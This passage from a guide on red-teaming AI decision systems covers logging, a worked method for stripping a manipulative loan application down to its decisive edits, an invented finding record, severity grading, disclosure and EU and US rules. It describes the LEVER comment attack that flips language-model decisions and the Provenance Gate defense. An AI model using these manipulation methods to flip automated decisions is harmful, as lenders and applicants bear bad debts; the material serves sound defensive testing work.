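Khatchadourian recommends recording the model's name along with the prompt, the program that interprets the model's answer, the state of any outside data and the settings that the software actually sent. In his study, the logs for two Claude models showed a temperature of zero, but the software never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. Anyone who repeated the test from the logs would have tested a different configuration.

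In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told them that reports need to include the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, because the same model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the systems' forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text field.

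The tester should save both inputs as complete files, because nobody can resubmit a description such as "reworded job title". The log should include every attempt, even those that failed or returned an error. Whenever a case's decision varied between runs, Khatchadourian's software rewrote its logs and replaced the results the model had looked up with empty lists. This removed evidence from the cases that most needed explaining.

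The rest of the record explains why the decision should have stayed the same, who could make the edit and what resources they would need. It also gives the number of attempts and repeats, the scores, and the effect on the person concerned. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), which deals with simulated attacks, also covers whether the operator noticed the attack.

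### Stripping a change down to the part that matters

A successful edit often includes parts that had no effect. Suppose a tester gets Omar's kitchen loan approved with an application that changes four things: the purpose code, his monthly expenses, the wording of his job title and the format of his phone number. The tester can then strip it down:

1. Undo one of the four edits and resubmit the application.
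2. If the system still approves it, leave that edit out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
3. Do the same for each of the other edits.
4. If a remaining edit has a size, look for the smallest size that works.
5. Check that the shorter version still gives no legitimate reason for a different decision.

Only the changes to the purpose code and the expenses turn out to be necessary, so the tester drops the changes to the job title and phone number. With the new purpose code, Omar has to understate his expenses by only $137. The tester can find this figure in eight queries by repeatedly halving the range between $0 and $200.

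Wang and colleagues did this with the comments in their LEVER attack, reserving 10 of the 100 queries per case for it. When a single comment was enough for the attack to succeed, that comment argued for a different reading of the criterion 62% of the time. An operator can respond by defining the criterion more precisely.

Removing edits one at a time can hide a second way to get the same result. If either of two edits would be enough, the procedure discards the first and keeps the second, so the tester should also try each edit alone. The smallest successful change barely crosses the threshold and may fail on the next run if scores vary, so the tester should also keep the $200 version for retests.

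### A completed record

This invented record describes the finding about Omar's loan.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | M-014, manipulation. See also C-015, inconsistency |
| System | Test copy of the live loan system, with credit model 3.2 and application form 8.1. Approves below a default risk of 0.20. Caching off |
| Original input | Invented applicant who wants a new kitchen. Purpose "major purchase", monthly expenses $1,900. Full file attached |
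| Changed input | Purpose "home improvement", monthly expenses $1,700. Everything else identical. Full file attached |
| Why the decision should stay the same | A kitchen fits both purposes, and the applicant's real expenses are still $1,900. The head of credit agreed to this before the test |
| Who could do it, and at what cost | Any applicant or broker, in two minutes. Nobody checks either field. A false figure could bring penalties if the lender discovered it |
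| Attempts | Approved on attempt 12 of a permitted 50, each with a different mix of edits. 12 more queries to strip down the change |
| Repeats | Original refused 5 times out of 5. Changed version approved 5 times out of 5 |
| Scores | Risk of 0.25 originally and 0.19 after both edits. 0.22 with only the new purpose, 0.21 with only the lower expenses |
| How common | Same two edits, one attempt each, on 200 randomly chosen refusals of kitchen loans: 18 approved (9%). Unchanged repeats: none approved |
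| Human review | None. The system approves automatically at this score |
| Effect | The lender makes a loan that its own rules forbid. The borrower takes on a debt with a one in four chance of default |
| Severity | High |
| Proposed remedy | Take expenses from bank statements |

### Grading severity

Software security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a weakness from 0 to 10. According to *From Description to Score* (2025), the system's base score combines how easy an attack is with its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and describes "intrinsic severity, not contextual risk". A lender and a hospital using the same model could therefore get the same base score for the same weakness, even though the lender risks a bad loan and the hospital risks leaving a patient untreated.

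*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) includes a grid that accounts for such differences. It combines the importance of an organization's task with the harm to the public, and irreversible harm always counts as high. The grid below applies the same idea to decision-support systems.

| | Easily reversed harm | Serious harm, partly reversible | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes hours of work, or happens to few people** | Low | Medium | High |
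| **Takes minutes, or happens to many people** | Medium | High | High |

Omar's edit has high severity because it takes minutes and may leave both him and the lender with a bad debt. Reversibility often depends on how soon someone notices the error. If Rosa's lender corrects her refusal within a week, she may lose nothing, but if she needed the loan to buy a house, the seller may have found another buyer by then.

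A tester should not lower a finding's grade just because few people know about the edit. The tester needed 12 attempts to find Omar's edit, but anyone who hears about it needs only one. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to assume that attackers know which inputs work, and not to dismiss rare outcomes that would do great harm.

That is one reason a flip rate misleads without its query budget. Wang and colleagues compared LEVER with a fixed opinion submitted once per case. On yes/no questions about short passages, the opinion flipped no decisions and LEVER flipped 22%, so limiting the number of attempts could help a great deal, provided that attackers can't practice on the same model elsewhere. On long stories, the opinion flipped 50% of decisions and LEVER flipped 66%, so a limit would help much less.

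### Separate entries for manipulation and inconsistency

The record above refers to a second entry because the same test revealed two faults. Two honest applicants who want the same kitchen may choose different purpose codes, and the system treats one code as slightly less risky.

| | Manipulation | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Omar changes the purpose and understates his expenses | Two applicants describe the same kitchen with different codes |
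| Main figure | Flip rate within a stated query budget | Flip rate under ordinary variation, minus the baseline |
| Remedy | Verify expenses | Merge the two codes, or retrain the model so that they have the same effect |
| When to close the entry | A new search with the same budget finds no edit that works | The flip rate is below the agreed limit, and the operator has reviewed past decisions |

If the lender starts taking expenses from bank statements, Omar's edit stops working. But an applicant whose risk is between 0.20 and about 0.225 under "major purchase" will still be refused with that code and approved with the other. If the lender had filed both faults as one entry, it would probably have closed the entry after fixing the expenses.

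Correcting the software helps only future applicants, but people already affected by an inconsistency may also deserve a new decision. If 1% of 100,000 yearly applications have the same blank field as Rosa's, the lender has about 1,000 files to review.

### Getting permission to test

Many products' terms restrict testing. TypeSafe's, for example, prohibit testing "the vulnerability of TypeSafe's system or network". Wang and colleagues tested TypeSafe's model Jev without asking permission. In their disclosure statement, they argue that they only measured the model's answers to ordinary requests, which is what the public interface is for. They used their own account, respected its limits, and sent only public test questions and invented records.

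Their reading is reasonable, but the company could argue that searching for inputs that make the model fail is vulnerability testing. Testers who work for an operator can avoid this dispute by getting written permission that specifies the systems, dates, number of queries and data. Independent testers may be unable to get such permission. *To Err is AI* (2024), which describes a public trial of flaw reporting, therefore calls for legal protection for independent testing of language models, even where a company has no reporting program.

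A fake résumé might take an interview from a real applicant who needs the job, and submitting a false loan application may be a crime. The journalists who tested interview tools in German avoided much of this risk by posting their own job ad. Testers should also keep real email addresses out of invented files, since a product may link them to real people's profiles, as Humantic AI did.

A test copy of the system avoids most of these problems, but OWASP AI Exchange advises giving it the same model version, prompts and configuration as the live system. The Japan AI Safety Institute says the operator should remove temporary accounts after the test and restore any protections relaxed for it.

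Real case files contain personal data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, extends the legal basis for using such data to detect certain biases. That doesn't give testers general permission to use applicants' files in other tests. They can often invent a case with the same relevant values and check that the outcome flips for it too. The record can then include the whole input without revealing anyone's personal data.

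### Whom to tell

The operator needs to know about faults in its form, threshold or procedures, and the model's developer needs to know about faults in the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends telling those concerned immediately if a fault is serious and urgent, instead of waiting for the finished report.

Wang and colleagues reported their attack to the developers of all the models they tested, including TypeSafe and Amazon Web Services. Each report contained comments that worked, the model version they worked on and a description of the Provenance Gate, the researchers' defense. They also decided to publish the attack because they believed motivated attackers could easily develop something similar.

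*To Err is AI* warns that disclosure can give attackers a guide to flaws that developers have not yet fixed. This objection is weaker for LEVER, because operators can use the Provenance Gate without waiting for a new model. The case for giving the developer time before publishing is stronger when a flaw has no available defense.

Finding the right place to report can be difficult. Several of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accept only security vulnerabilities, which could exclude Rosa's finding about the blank field because no attacker was involved. Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, and the number of fields in the report form ranges from 7 to 53.

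Longpre and colleagues built a form for reporting any kind of flaw. It has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and public databases. It asks early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. Rosa's case has caused harm, but nobody could use it that way. Omar's edit could be used to do harm, but has caused none if nobody has used it yet. The form does not prepare reports for regulators, and its creators have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

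Public databases also record unintended faults. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the interview tools that gave good scores to answers in German, and it lists job candidates and employers among those presumably harmed.

Developers sometimes respond to a report by changing the documentation instead of the model. In the *To Err is AI* trial, developers changed their model's documentation to exclude legal advice after reports of incidents involving it. This warning helps careful customers, but the model will still answer legal questions from everyone else.

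### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and emergency triage. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. They must also resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses.

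The Article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no maximum flip rate. It is unclear whether the rule on third parties covers Omar, since the lender authorized him to fill in the form. The rule on errors and inconsistencies may fit his case better.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the documents a provider must keep, including the system's version, the test data and procedures, the measures of robustness, and the test logs, with reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also explain why its performance measures are appropriate. A record like the one above would supply much of this information.

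These requirements do not apply yet. Under the amended dates from the Council of the EU (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses named above and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it has no end date for a bank's credit model.

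American banks have even more freedom. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance in place since 2011. It recommends that independent experts challenge a bank's models, and that the bank normally validate models before first use and monitor them afterward, including models from vendors. But it "does not set forth enforceable standards", and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

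The guidance also excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software. It is unclear whether a typed decision model counts as generative, because it is a language model but writes no text. The exclusion for rule-based software might cover the step that turned Rosa's blank field into a zero, although the guidance treats poor input data as a source of model risk. A bank that tested only what the guidance clearly covers could miss both the model and that step.

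Voluntary standards explain how to test but let each organization decide what result is acceptable. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) asks organizations to evaluate and document reliability, security and resilience, but does not set how much risk they may accept. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC describe metamorphic testing and other methods in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), and mathematical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks in ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023). Their ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organization manages AI, so a certificate under it does not show that a system has a low flip rate. Under the OWASP AI Exchange, a system fails if the organization cannot accept the harm, given how likely the attack is. The Exchange also asks testers of AI agents to report how often an attack succeeds, not just whether it can.

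An operator should set its own limit before the test. Otherwise, it can call any result appropriate afterward. A lender with 100,000 applications a year might decide that ordinary rewording may change at most 0.1% of decisions, or about 100 a year. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need to test about 3,000 independent cases and find no changed decisions.

### Retesting after a fix or an update

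The operator should keep every case whose outcome flipped in a permanent test set and rerun it after each change. A repaired system must pass this set, but passing is weak evidence that the fix works, because developers may have corrected only those cases. The tester can give the developers half the cases and hold back the rest, then search for new ones with the same method and query budget. That search should run against the repaired system, just as an attack adapted to a defense is tested against that defense.

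Suppose a tester finds an edit for each of 40 refused applications that gets it approved. After a fix, only 2 of those edits still work. The tester then searches 100 new refusals and finds edits that work for 30 of them, compared with 32 of another 100 before the fix. The developers have fixed most of the known examples but hardly reduced the fault.

Some old cases may pass a retest even if nothing was fixed, because the tester selected them for having flipped, and an unstable decision may not flip again. If the old version is still available, running the same cases on both versions shows how much of the improvement comes from the fix.

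A retest also has to include ordinary cases and edits that should change the decision. When Wang and colleagues tried to stop LEVER by sending low-confidence answers to a person for review, the rule also sent 56 of 216 correct decisions that had been made without any outside comments. An operator who reran only the attacks would not have noticed these extra reviews.

Different changes call for different tests:

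| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Model version or training data | The whole test set, the baseline and a new search |
| Wording of the question or its options | All cases that use the question, including edits that should change the answer |
| Threshold | Decisions recalculated from the stored scores, then a new search near the new threshold |
| Form, file converter or outside data source | Blank fields, file formats and contradictory records, from the original document to the final decision |
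| What reviewers see, or their instructions | The test of human reviewers |

Khatchadourian advises changing one component at a time and reusing the same cases. If a lender installs a new model and a new form on the same day, it can't tell which one caused a higher flip rate. Operators should also run a small part of the test set on a schedule, perhaps weekly, to catch unannounced vendor updates.
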